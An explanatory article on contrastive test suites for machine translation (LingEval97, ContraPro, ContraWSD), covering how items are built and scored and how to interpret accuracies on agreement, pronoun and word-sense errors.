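# Contrastive Test Suites for Machine Translation: Word Senses and Long-Distance Agreement

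## Testing a translation system on one kind of error

Developers usually judge a machine translation system by one figure for overall quality, averaged over hundreds or thousands of sentences. A contrastive test suite instead checks a single linguistic skill. Each item consists of a source sentence, a reference translation that the testers take as correct (usually written by a human), and one or more contrastive translations, which are copies of the reference with a single deliberate error of a chosen kind. The system scores each of these translations rather than producing its own, and the item counts as solved when the reference gets the highest score. The share of solved items is the system's contrastive accuracy.

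Much of this work concerns subject-verb agreement and word-sense disambiguation (WSD). Subject-verb agreement requires a verb's form to match its subject in number and person, which gets harder when many words separate the two. WSD means working out which meaning of an ambiguous word the writer intended. In translation, that meaning determines the choice of target word. For example, English *letter* becomes German *Brief* when it means a piece of mail and *Buchstabe* when it means a character of the alphabet.

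### What an overall score leaves out

The best-known overall score is BLEU, which has been the standard measure of translation quality for over two decades, according to the thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). BLEU measures how many of the sequences of one to four words in a system's output also occur in a human reference translation, and it penalizes output that is too short.

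In BLEU's count, one wrong verb in the middle of a long sentence keeps one single word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four words from matching the reference. A good synonym that is missing from the reference has the same effect. In *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn criticized BLEU more generally for giving every word equal weight and having no means of matching synonyms that the references lack. They calculated that the phrases of one 18-token translation could be reordered in at least 40,320 ways, some of them nonsensical, without lowering its score. They concluded that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

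Newer metrics use neural networks to compare meanings and match human ratings more closely, as *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) reports. But their scores are still averaged over many sentences, so if a hard agreement case appears in one sentence out of fifty, a system can get every such case wrong and lose very little of its score. WMT (2026), the annual machine translation conference, invites researchers to submit special test suites partly because serious flaws can become "hidden in the average" among seemingly perfect translations.

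Writing sentences specifically to test a translation system is a much older idea than neural translation. King and Falkedal (1990) discussed it for the systems of their day in *Using Test Suites in Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*. Heid and Hildenbrand (1991), in *Some practical experience with the use of test suites*, tried it on the French–German output of SYSTRAN, an early commercial system. Later in the decade, the TSNLP project built more than 4,000 annotated items each for English, French and German, according to its ISLRN catalogue entry, *TSNLP (Test Suites for NLP Testing)* (2014).

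A modern descendant is the challenge set of Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*. They wrote 108 short English sentences whose closest French equivalents differ from them in structure. Each system translated the sentences, and three native speakers of French answered one yes/no question about each output, for instance whether the verb agreed with its subject. The results matched BLEU poorly. The better of two phrase-based systems (an older type that assembles a translation from stored phrase pairs) scored 2.3 BLEU points above the other, but only 1 percentage point higher on the challenge set. A neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU points above the better phrase-based one, but 21 percentage points higher on the challenge set. The drawback is that people have to read every output of every system, which is why the set has only 108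 sentences.

### Models that can score any sentence

Neural systems made this kind of testing easier, because a neural translation model is a conditional language model. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the source sentence and the target words so far. In ordinary use, the system searches for a probable target sentence and outputs it as its 1-best translation. The same model can also assign a probability to any target sentence it is given, good or bad. Phrase-based systems often could not do this for a human reference translation, because no combination of their stored phrases produced it.

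A translation system takes in and produces text as tokens. Common words are whole tokens, and rare words are split into fragments. An encoder turns the source tokens into vectors, lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. A decoder then produces the target tokens one at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's vectors and the target tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

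Three network designs have dominated this work. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sentence step by step, keeping a running summary, so the summary must retain information about a subject through every step until the verb. The LSTM, a widely used kind of RNN, has gates that control what the summary keeps. Translation RNNs also have an attention mechanism that lets the decoder draw directly on any source position.

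A convolutional neural network (CNN) computes each vector from a small window of neighbouring tokens. Stacking layers lets it use more distant tokens. The Transformer replaces both the running summary and the windows with attention, which connects each token directly with the others in the sentence (in the decoder, with the earlier ones), so a subject and its verb are one step apart however many words separate them.

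Popescu-Belis (2019), in *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, dates the breakthrough of RNNs with attention to the 2016 WMT competition. A strong convolutional model appeared in May 2017, the Transformer overtook it a month later, and by 2018 nearly every system in WMT's news translation task was a Transformer. Many current systems use large language models, most of which are Transformers that have no separate encoder and process the source and translation as one sequence. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe an entry in which such models write a pool of candidate translations and then compare them in pairs to pick the winner.

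### From language models to translation

Comparing a right and a wrong form began with plain language models, which have no source sentence. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, gave a network the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and checked whether it gave *are* a higher probability than *is*. *Cabinet* is an agreement attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. It misleads any system that matches the verb to the nearest noun.

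Linzen and colleagues' language model got 6.78% of the test sentences, which came from Wikipedia, wrong. It did worse than chance when there were several attractors between the subject and the verb. A far larger language model from Google still failed on 28.5% of the sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone does not teach a network this kind of agreement. But Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) repeated the test in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* and found that LSTMs do learn it if they have enough capacity.

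Sennrich (2017), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, applied this method to translation. Developers of systems that write their output letter by letter had argued from BLEU scores on long sentences that the output was coherent. Sennrich doubted that BLEU could show this and therefore used a program to insert errors into human translations from English into German. The resulting test suite, LingEval97, contains about 97,000 pairs of correct and altered translations.

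Three systems that differed mainly in their text units scored 26.7, 26.0 and 26.2 BLEU on the 2016 test set, so they looked about equally good. But on subject-verb agreement, the system that output larger word fragments reached 93.4% accuracy, while the two that output single characters reached 91.2% and 91.5%.

Adding the source sentence also makes the test stricter. German *sie* means both *she* and *they*, and only the verb form shows which is meant. A plain language model may accept either verb form after *sie*, but a translation model has the English pronoun as input and should prefer the form that matches it.

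The method has two drawbacks. Popescu-Belis points out that it needs the model's probabilities, which online translation services do not provide. Sennrich acknowledged from the start that a system that ranks two given sentences correctly may still make the same error in its own translation.

### The score and the decision

For a source sentence $X$ and a target sentence $Y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{|Y|}$, the usual score, in the form that Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, give, is the average log-probability per token:

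$$\text{score}(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{i=1}^{|Y|} \log p(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Logarithms turn a long product of small probabilities into a sum, and the division by $|Y|$ is the length normalisation. The score is never positive, and a value closer to zero means a more probable sentence. With a reference $R$ and contrastive translations $C_1, \dots, C_k$, the model solves the item if

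$$\text{score}(R \mid X) > \max_j \, \text{score}(C_j \mid X).$$

Against several wrong translations, then, the reference has to beat all of them. Beating most of them earns nothing.

In this example, the English sentence is *The keys to the cabinet are old*. The reference is *Die Schlüssel zum Schrank sind alt*, and the contrastive translation has the singular verb *ist* in place of *sind*. The probabilities below are invented, and the example leaves out the end-of-sentence marker.

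| Token | Reference | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Schlüssel | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| zum | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Schrank | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| sind / ist | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| alt | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum of natural logs | −1.93 | −2.62 |
| Score (sum ÷ 6) | −0.32 | −0.44 |

The reference gets the higher probability. The words before the verb are the same in both translations, so their probabilities cancel out and the comparison depends only on the verb and the words after it. Here *alt* is equally probable after either verb form. In a real model, the probabilities of later words often differ too, because the decoder computes them from the preceding words, which in one translation include the error.

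Both variants have six tokens, so dividing by the length doesn't change which one scores higher. Problems arise when the lengths differ. Suppose the sentence ends in a different verb, *Die Schlüssel zum Schrank rosten* ("are rusting"), and the error is the singular *rostet*. Suppose also that the tokenizer keeps *rosten* whole but splits *rostet* into *rost* and *et*, and that the model gives *rosten* a probability of 0.12, *rost* 0.10, and *et* after *rost* 0.9.

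The correct verb is then more probable than the wrong one, 0.12 against 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the reference also has the higher total log-probability, −3.32 against −3.60. But the reference has five tokens and the contrastive translation has six, so their averages per token are −0.66 and −0.60. The wrong sentence scores higher on this measure because the easily predicted ending *et* raises its average.

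Going back to plain sums does not solve the problem in general. Each extra token can only lower a sum, so sums favour short sentences, which is a problem when the planted error is an omission. In agreement items, the two verb forms are usually of similar length, so this bias should be small. Word-sense items replace one word with an entirely different one, so the number of tokens can easily differ.

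### Reading an accuracy

A model that guesses gets half the items right if each has one contrastive translation, and 1 in $k+1$ if each has $k$. According to Popescu-Belis, items in ContraWSD, a suite for ambiguous words, have on average 3.5 contrastive translations in one language pair and 2.2 in the other. Chance is therefore roughly 22% and 31%, or slightly more, because the number varies from item to item. An accuracy of 70% is far above chance on ContraWSD but would be poor on an agreement suite.

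Some simple strategies do better than blind guessing. In the corpus of Linzen and colleagues, 68% of the subjects were singular, so always choosing the singular is right 68% of the time. They also trained a network only on the nouns before each verb, and it predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time, so those nouns are enough for most sentences. A score of 95% on ordinary sentences is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned any grammar, and a suite has to contain hard cases, or report them separately, before its accuracy means much.

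Systems often can't reach 100% accuracy, because some reference translations contain mistakes and some items don't give enough information to choose the right translation. For example, German has to express the gender of "the 20-year-old", but the English text doesn't give it. The human ceiling is the accuracy people reach on the same items.

Sennrich estimated the accuracy ceiling by taking 20 pairs per category that his best system got wrong and trying to pick the right variant himself. For subject-verb agreement, the ceiling was 99.8% and the system scored 96.6%, so nearly all of its errors were real. For noun-phrase agreement, the figures were 99.4% and 98.7%, so close to half of the system's apparent errors may be due to faulty test pairs, though 20 pairs is a small sample for that estimate.

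When accuracies are close to 100%, it helps to compare error rates instead. Linzen and colleagues' language model was right in 93.2% of cases, and a network they trained specifically to predict the verb's number was right in 99.2%. The gap is only six points, but the language model made eight times as many errors. In Sennrich's comparison, one of the character-level systems scored 91.2% on agreement where another system scored 93.4%, so it made a third more errors.

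Then there is sampling error. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ independent items, the 95% interval is about

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 71% on 7,243 items, this comes to plus or minus 1 point. The best system that Isabelle and colleagues tested succeeded on 68% of their 108 sentences, which gives a margin of almost 9 points. The 21-point gain mentioned above is therefore hard to attribute to luck, while a 1-point gain on this set is about one sentence.

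That formula assumes independent items. ContraWSD has on average 90 sentences for each word sense, and a model that has never learned a sense will tend to fail on most of them. A standard correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same group. With $m = 90$ and an illustrative correlation of just 0.1, the interval of 1 point grows to more than 3. Two systems that differ by 2 points on such a suite may not differ on a new selection of words.

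## Agreement between distant words in LingEval97 and ContraPro

Sennrich built LingEval97 from WMT's English–German news test sets for 2009 to 2016. They contain 22,191 English sentences, each with a human German translation. The program that inserts the errors can make several altered copies of one translation, so these sentences yielded 97,408 pairs.

### From news sentences to test pairs

One example on the *LingEval97* GitHub page is *Prague Stock Market falls to minus by the end of the trading day*. The reference translation begins *Die Prager Börse stürzt*, and the program made three altered copies of it. One has *Der* instead of *Die*, the wrong article for the feminine noun *Börse*. Another has an extra *nicht* ("not"). The third has the plural verb *stürzen* instead of the singular *stürzt*.

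The program found places to insert errors using ParZu, a German parser that works out which words depend on which, and so which noun is the subject of which verb. It also used a morphology tool, which analyses the form of a word (*stürzt* is third person singular) and can produce its other forms. Word counts from the training data provided other information, such as which names the systems had never seen. Sennrich's paper describes rules for five phenomena, and the table splits negation into its two directions.

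| Phenomenon | What the program changes | Pairs | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun-phrase agreement | Gender of a singular definite article | 21,813 | 99.4% |
| Subject-verb agreement | Number of the verb (*wird* → *werden*) | 35,105 | 99.8% |
| Separable verb particle | Puts in a particle that never occurs with the verb in the training data (*ruht sich aus* → *an*) | 2,450 | 99.8% |
| Negation, inserted | Adds *nicht* or the prefix *un-*, or turns *ein* ("a") into *kein* ("no") | 22,760 | 99.9% |
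| Negation, deleted | The same changes in reverse | 4,043 | 98.5% |
| Names unseen in training | Swaps two neighbouring letters (*Ensigns* → *Enisgns*) | 3,490 | 99.0% |

The other 7,747 pairs belong to three smaller categories. In 4,950 of them the verb has the wrong auxiliary (*haben* for *sein* or the reverse), in 277 the first two parts of a long compound noun are swapped, and 2,520 contain the pronoun *sie*, discussed separately below.

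Sennrich preferred to skip doubtful places rather than cover every one, because automatic analysis makes mistakes. The German article *der*, for example, can be masculine nominative, but it can also be feminine dative or genitive. A program that is wrong about a noun's case may introduce a different error from the intended one. An accidental case error would also have made the item too easy, because the neighbouring words often reveal it. The program therefore changed an article's gender only where case and number were unambiguous. Accuracy on these pairs may not carry over to the ambiguous cases.

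Verbs need less caution because swapping a verb's number should produce a wrong sentence even if the parser picks the wrong noun as the subject. That mistake affects only the label that records the distance between subject and verb.

The distance label is the difference between the positions of the two words in the German sentence. *Börse* and *stürzt* are adjacent, so their distance is 1, while *Die* and *Börse* have one word between them, so their distance is 2. For errors involving a content word, the file also records how often the word occurs in the training data, using the lower of the two counts for a subject and its verb. Word frequency matters about as much as distance. The top-ranked system of WMT 2016 solved 98.3% of the pairs whose word occurs more than 10,000 times and 93.8% of those whose word occurs six to ten times.

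The human ceiling for subject-verb agreement is fairly secure, although it rests on the 20 failures that Sennrich checked himself. That same WMT system failed on 1,198 of the 35,105 pairs, or 3.4%. If he missed one of the 20, the ceiling is 99.8%, because a twentieth of 3.4% is about 0.2%. One miss in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%, but even that would leave the ceiling above 99%. He also counted every undecidable pair as a miss, although guessing would have solved half of them. However, the calculation assumes that all the pairs the system solved are sound. Faulty pairs could also still be more common at the longest distances, because the ceiling is a single figure for the whole category.

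### The first distance sweep

A recurrent network that writes letter by letter takes far more steps between a subject and its verb than one that writes in larger word fragments. In German, a subject and a verb 16 words apart are roughly a hundred letters apart, and each letter is one step.

Sennrich ran a distance sweep on his three recurrent systems with nearly equal BLEU scores, computing subject-verb agreement accuracy separately for each distance between the subject and the verb.

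| System reads → writes | Distance 1 | Over 15 words | All distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word fragments → word fragments | 95.2% | 90.7% | 93.4% |
| Word fragments → characters | 94.0% | 85.2% | 91.2% |
| Characters → characters | 94.5% | 82.3% | 91.5% |

All three systems have similar error rates when the verb is next to its subject. When the two are more than 15 words apart, the fragment system's error rate roughly doubles, from 4.8% to 9.3%, while the pure character system's more than triples, from 5.5% to 17.7%.

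The average over all distances can't distinguish a system that is slightly worse at German verb forms everywhere from one that handles them well but loses information about the subject before reaching the verb. Either weakness could produce a deficit of two points. In the sweep over distance, the first lowers the whole curve and the second tilts it. The character systems mostly show a tilt, which fits the explanation that longer sequences cause the deficit.

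This doesn't show in the average because long distances are rare. According to the counts on GitHub, the LingEval97 categories with recorded distances contain 66,838 pairs, of which 36,685 have distance 1 and only 844 have a distance above 15. Even if all 844 were subject-verb pairs, they would be 2.4% of that category, and a gap of 8.4 points on them would move its average by 0.2 points.

Small differences in the sweep are also hard to interpret, because each long-distance accuracy is based on at most 844 pairs and has a margin of error of at least 2 points. The 8.4-point gap between the fragment system and the pure character system is much larger than that, but the 2.9-point gap between the two character systems is not, so it remains unclear whether reading characters, as opposed to writing them, lowers accuracy.

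Scores at single distances are noisier. Over all categories together, the top-ranked WMT 2016 system scored 96.3% at distance 14 (242 pairs) and 93.1% at distance 15 (217 pairs), a drop that is most likely chance. Its score falls from 98.0% at distance 1 to 94.8% at distance 4, then stays near 95% up to distance 12. But noun-phrase pairs are easier and their two words usually stand close together, so they must be over-represented at short distances. Part of the early fall therefore comes from a change in the kind of item.

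The character systems' one advantage was on unseen names, where they solved 98.6% and 98.3% of the pairs, against 96.1% for the fragment system. Sennrich concluded that developers faced a trade-off between handling new words and getting sentence-level grammar right. In *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?*, Libovický, Schmid and Fraser (2021) found that character systems still struggled to match fragment systems, generalised no better to new word forms, and almost never appeared in competitive WMT entries.

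LingEval97 records the distance between subject and verb for each of its 35,105 agreement pairs, so anyone who can score the pairs can test a new model at each distance. *Why Self-Attention?* (Tang, Müller and colleagues, 2018) compared recurrent, convolutional and Transformer systems this way. *Learning Source Phrase Representations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) added representations of whole phrases to a Transformer. The resulting model improved on a large standard Transformer most clearly when more than 10 tokens separated verb and subject.

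*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) replaced most of the encoder's learned attention with fixed patterns. Even though these patterns cover mainly nearby words, long-distance agreement did not suffer in a model with six encoder layers and one decoder layer. Accuracy fell clearly only when the researchers also switched off the one remaining learned attention head, a drop they attributed to worse translation in general.

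### What the distance label leaves out

The distance label only counts word positions in the German sentence, and several other things change along with it. A sweep over distance therefore doesn't show by itself that distance makes agreement hard.

The distance between subject and verb can differ between English and German. German puts the verb at the end of a subordinate clause, so *that the plan will be approved* becomes *dass der Plan verabschiedet wird*, with the participle between subject and verb. In English the two are adjacent. A translation system can use the English sentence at every step, so where the English verb shows its number (*is* or *are*, but not *will*), the system may not need the German subject at all. Two items with the same distance label can therefore require a system to link words over quite different distances.

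Parser errors leave the pairs valid but can put them at the wrong distance, which matters most at distances with few pairs. Suppose the parser wrongly labelled 1% of the 36,685 pairs at distance 1 as above 15. They would make up more than 40% of the 844 pairs in that range, and since most of them would be easy, they would flatten the slope. How often such errors occur in LingEval97 is unknown, but a check of a similar method gives some idea of the scale. Choshen and Abend (2019), in *Automatically Extracting Challenge Sets for Non-local Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, used a parser to find sentences in which parts of one expression are separated, such as a verb and its particle. They read over 180 of the German sentences and 81 of the English ones, and 85% to 87% contained the construction they were looking for.

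Choshen and Abend also controlled for sentence length, since a long distance requires a long sentence. Human annotators judged that a Transformer had correctly translated 60% of the German expressions at distance 1, 54% at distance 2 and 38% at distance 5. To test whether length caused this decline, Choshen and Abend drew 100 comparison sets for each test set and distance, matching every sentence with an ordinary one whose length differed by no more than one. From German to English, the test sets got a lower BLEU score than every matched set. From English to German, the trend was similar but weaker. Length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for split expressions. Nobody has run this control on the agreement items of LingEval97.

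The most serious omission concerns the nouns between subject and verb. A longer gap is more likely to contain an attractor, a noun whose number differs from the subject's. Linzen and colleagues separated the effects of distance and attractors in a network trained specifically to predict the number of English verbs. When no noun intervened, its error rate hardly increased up to a distance of 15 words. When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, the error rate was 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, compared with 0.7% and 1.4% when that noun matched the subject. With four attractors, the error rate reached 17.6%.

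Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, reached the same conclusion for large language models. Their suite has 128,321 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences in 101 languages. They used regression to predict the model's margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two sentences, from several properties of the item. Distance had no negative effect. The margin shrank with nouns that differed from the subject in number and grew with nouns that matched it. It also shrank when the correct verb form split into more tokens than the wrong one, so tokenization can distort even agreement items, where the two variants differ by a single ending.

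Templates offer more control than corpus sentences if they vary each factor separately. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) has 700 pairs each for zero, one, two and three attractors. Every extra attractor brings a preposition and an article with it, so distance grows with the number of misleading nouns, and a drop in performance could be due to either. *Learning from Context* (2026) varies distance separately from whether the intervening nouns match the subject in number, with 128 templates at every distance except distance 1. The researchers then changed only the subject's number and checked whether the verb followed. They tested two diffusion language models, which produce text by removing noise from it step by step. Even with these controls, one model's success generally fell with distance, while the other model rarely followed the subject at all.

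LingEval97 does not record intervening nouns, so the slope of a single system mixes the effect of distance with the effects of everything that comes with it. Comparisons between systems are safer, because all three of Sennrich's systems scored the same 844 or fewer long-distance pairs, with the same nouns and lengths. The steeper decline of the character systems is therefore a real difference between them and the fragment system, but it could reflect how easily a stray noun misleads them rather than how long they retain the subject.

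### When the wrong verb is still good German

The German pronoun *sie* can mean "she" or "they", so changing the number of its verb changes the meaning but keeps the sentence grammatical. *Sie hat gewonnen* means "she has won", and *sie haben gewonnen* means "they have won". Sennrich kept the 2,520 pairs of this kind separate from ordinary agreement.

Sennrich's three systems all scored between 87% and 87.2% on the examples where only the English sentence can settle the verb's number, and the top-ranked WMT 2016 system reached 90%. His systems' error rate of about 13% is one and a half times the character systems' rate on ordinary agreement and about twice the fragment system's. Their scores may be nearly identical because the verb's number depends on the English sentence. The choice between fragments and characters made almost no difference here, although it made a large one when a system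 had to carry a subject's number across a long German sentence.

Sennrich did not report human accuracy on these pairs, so some of the 13% may be items that no one could solve. For example, English writers often refer to a team or a company as *they*. The German nouns *Mannschaft* and *Firma* are feminine singular, so the reference translation may well have *sie* with a singular verb. From the English sentence alone, a plural verb would look right.

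### Pronouns whose gender depends on another sentence

That last difficulty comes from grammatical gender. English *it* becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, depending on whether the noun it refers to, its antecedent, is masculine, feminine or neuter in German. The antecedent is often in an earlier sentence. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) presented ContraPro, a test suite for this problem.

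In one ContraPro item, the English sentence is *It could get tangled in your hair*, and the sentence before it mentions a bat. *Fledermaus* is feminine, so the reference begins with *Sie*, while the contrastive translations begin with *Er* and *Es*. Without the preceding sentence, all three translations are correct, so a system that translates one sentence at a time can only guess. Its best guess is usually *es*, since in the training data that Müller and colleagues used, *it* corresponded to *es* in 33% of cases, to *sie* in 8% and to *er* in 6%.

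Müller and colleagues took their material from film and television subtitles. They used software that links each English word to its German counterpart, a parser for each language, and coreference tools, which group the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing into chains. They kept a sentence pair only if it met all of these conditions:

- The English sentence contains *it* and the German one contains *er*, *sie* or *es* as a third person singular pronoun.
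- The software links the two pronouns to each other.
- Both pronouns belong to a coreference chain.
- The nouns in those chains that the pronouns refer to are also linked to each other.

This discarded most of the candidates, a loss they accepted because coreference tools make many mistakes. From the rest they randomly drew 4,000 items for each German pronoun, 12,000 in all. For each item, the program replaced the correct pronoun with each of the other two. It also changed possessives such as *seine* ("his" or "its") to match the new gender, because a mismatch within the sentence would have revealed the error. Since each item has two wrong variants, random guessing gets a third of the items right.

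The items for *es* are less reliable than the others. The German coreference tool does not resolve *es*, which very often refers to nothing in particular, so the researchers had to rely on the English coreference chain alone for these items.

Each item gives the distance in sentences between the pronoun and its antecedent. Distance 0 means that the antecedent is in the same sentence as the pronoun, and distance 1 means that it is in the sentence before. Müller and colleagues balanced the three pronouns but not the distances. They scored the items with recurrent and Transformer systems, some of which also received the preceding sentence. The best recurrent system used a second encoder for the previous English sentence and had the previous German sentence prepended to the current one.

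| Distance in sentences | Items | Share of *es* | Recurrent, no context | Recurrent, best with context | Transformer, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 | 36% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| 1 | 7,075 | 27% | 38% | 58% | 38% |
| 2 | 1,510 | 42% | 47% | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 573 | 48% | 52% | 55% | 49% |
| Over 3 | 442 | 75% | 67% | 75% | 65% |
| All | 12,000 | 33% | 44% | 60% | 47% |

From distance 1 onwards, accuracy rises as the antecedent gets further away, even for systems that see no context, because the share of *es* items rises from 27% at distance 1 to 75% beyond distance 3. A program that always chose *es* would have exactly these accuracies. The recurrent system without context comes close to doing this, solving 85% of the items for *es*, 31% of those for *sie* and 17% of those for *er*. Müller and colleagues suspect that the longer distances contain so many *es* items because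 these items were selected permissively.

Tang and Hardmeier (2024) found the same rise six years later in *Mention Attention for Pronoun Translation*. A Transformer that processes one sentence at a time scored 76.2% at distance 0, 38.5% at distance 1 and 51.3% at greater distances. Always choosing *es* would give 49% in that last group, so most of the apparent recovery is possible without knowing the antecedent.

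A single curve on ContraPro therefore means little, and it helps to compare two systems at each distance. Adding a sentence of context improved the recurrent system by 20 points at distance 1, where the decisive noun is in that sentence. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the extra sentence supplied the gender. The gain came almost entirely from the rarer pronouns. Accuracy rose from 17% to 45% on *er* and from 31% to 48% on *sie*, but only from 85% to 87% on *es*. BLEU rose by 1.2 and 0.4 points on two news test sets.

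At distance 2 the same system still gained 8 points, although the noun lay outside the single sentence of context it received. Müller and colleagues explain this with an example in which *What's with the door?* is followed by *It won't open* and then *Is it locked?* The noun is two sentences before the last *it*, but the German line in between is *Sie geht nicht auf*, and its *Sie* shows that the noun is feminine. A system that has this German line can copy the pronoun without having seen the noun. Systems that received only the previous English sentence lacked this information, and the two recurrent ones did no better at distance 2 than the system without context.

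The tester chooses how many preceding sentences a system gets, according to the instructions on *ContraPro*'s GitHub page. The German ones come from the human translation, so the gender clue in them is always correct, whereas it may be wrong when a system has to translate the earlier lines itself.

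## Ambiguous words with checked wrong translations in ContraWSD

German grammar determines which verb ending is wrong, so a program can insert agreement errors by rule. Errors in word meaning take more preparation. To build a wrong translation of the German noun *Schlange*, which means either "snake" or "queue", testers first need a list of its English translations and their meanings. Rios, Mascarell and Sennrich (2017) compiled such lists for translation from German into English and into French in *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Sense Embeddings*, and the resulting test suite is ContraWSD.

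Some earlier tests of word choice blanked out the translation of the ambiguous word and checked whether the system filled in the same word as the human translator. A system that chose a good synonym got no credit. Scoring fixed sentences avoids this problem, provided that none of the sentences labeled wrong is a correct translation.

### From *Schlange* to a test item

Rios and colleagues started from the translation tables of existing phrase-based systems, which list the English or French words that alignment software has matched with each German word in translated text. They looked for nouns with clearly distinct translations, then cleaned the lists by hand because automatic alignment also produces wrong matches.

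Next they clustered the translations of each noun. Two translations belong to the same cluster if translators use them interchangeably at least sometimes, and each cluster counts as one sense. *Schlange* has two clusters in English, one with *snake* and *serpent* and one with *line* and *queue*. *Abzug* has three in French: *rétraction* and *sortie* for a withdrawal, *gâchette* for a trigger, and *déduction* and *soustraction* for a discount.

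They then searched for sentences with these nouns in collections of translated text, including WMT test sets, books, bank news, EU publications, UN documents and, for French, film subtitles. In one sentence, a traveller joins a queue (*stellte mich in die Schlange*), which the human translator rendered as *got in the line*. The program replaced *line* with each word from the other cluster, producing *got in the snake* and *got in the serpent*. It did not insert *queue*, because that would also be correct.

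The number of contrastive translations per item depends on how many words the other clusters contain. An item for *Schlange* has two, and a French item whose reference contains *gâchette* has four.

| | German–English | German–French |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | 84 | 71 |
| Items | 7,243 | 6,746 |
| Contrastive translations per item (average) | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The 2017 results are based on these item counts. A later release of the German–English set has 7,359 items, so accuracies from different papers may be measured on slightly different sets.

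### Removing the easy clues

A system could solve an item without using the context if the replacement made the English ungrammatical or if the form of the German word revealed its meaning. The following rules are meant to prevent this.

| Rule | Example | Clue it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns only, no ambiguity between parts of speech | *Flucht* ("escape") and *flucht* ("curses") | The word's role in the sentence |
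| No senses that differ in German gender | *der Leiter* ("leader") and *die Leiter* ("ladder") | The German article |
| No German word forms with only one meaning | *Schuld* is "guilt" or "debt", but *Schulden* is only "debts" | The German ending |
| The replacement has the same number as the original | *line* becomes *snake*, never *snakes* | Agreement with the verb or article |
| In French, the replacement also has the same gender, and the program adjusts articles before vowels | *la gâchette* becomes *la soustraction* | The French article |
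| No sentences whose context settles the meaning at once | *Absatz* ("heel", "sales" or "paragraph") before a number is almost certainly a paragraph | The neighbouring word |

The rules leave one clue in the English translation. *Got in the snake* is odd English whatever the German sentence was, so an English language model that never saw the German would probably reject it too. A system that solves the item this way is using context, but it may be relying on the English words of the human translation rather than the German source.

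### Why rare senses get as many items as common ones

In ordinary text, one sense of a noun often dominates. If nine out of ten occurrences of *Schlange* meant "snake", a system that always preferred *snake* would get 90% of a random sample right while ignoring the context.

Rios and colleagues included 100 sentences for each sense, or all they could find if there were fewer. For a noun with $s$ senses and 100 sentences per sense, always choosing the most common sense gets 100 of the $100s$ sentences right, or $1/s$ of them. Choosing a sense at random also gets $1/s$ right on average, so knowing which sense is most common gives no advantage.

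The two sets together cover only 65 ambiguous words, as Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2019) point out in *The MUCOW test suite at WMT 2019*, with about 2.4 senses each. German–English has about 35 nouns and 84 senses, so if every sense had the same number of items, always choosing the most common sense would solve about 42% of them. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because 100 items per sense would give 8,400 items rather than the actual 7,243, and the missing ones presumably belong to rare senses. Even if each noun's most common sense has its full 100 items, the strategy solves at most 3,500 of the 7,243, or 48%.

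A system that has learned one usual translation for each noun, and nothing about context, can score above 40%, so this is a more useful baseline than the 22% for random guessing among the sentences.

### What the 2017 systems got right

The first systems tested on ContraWSD were recurrent networks trained on 2.1 million sentence pairs from European Parliament proceedings and news commentary. They solved 71% of the German–English items and 70% of the German–French ones. Two human annotators, one for each language pair, picked the correct translation in about 96% of the German–English cases they saw and 93% of the German–French ones. Later systems have closed this gap.

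The averages hide a steep dependence on how often a sense occurs in the training data.

| Occurrences in training | Senses, German–English | Accuracy | Senses, German–French | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 2 | 98% | 2 | 99% |
| 5,001–10,000 | 7 | 96% | 1 | 100% |
| 2,001–5,000 | 4 | 94% | 3 | 74% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 6 | 86% | 3 | 93% |
| 501–1,000 | 8 | 74% | 6 | 83% |
| 201–500 | 17 | 78% | 16 | 84% |
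| 101–200 | 9 | 61% | 9 | 75% |
| 51–100 | 8 | 79% | 6 | 52% |
| 21–50 | 9 | 41% | 8 | 53% |
| 0–20 | 14 | 31% | 17 | 49% |

The network's 31% accuracy on the rarest German–English senses is below the 42% expected from choosing a sense at random, which suggests that it favored more common senses. It did not always choose the most common sense, though, because doing so would have solved almost none of these items.

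The decline is uneven. German–English senses with 51 to 100 occurrences did better than any of the three classes above them. Most classes contain fewer than ten senses, so one unusually easy or hard word can change the result for its class.

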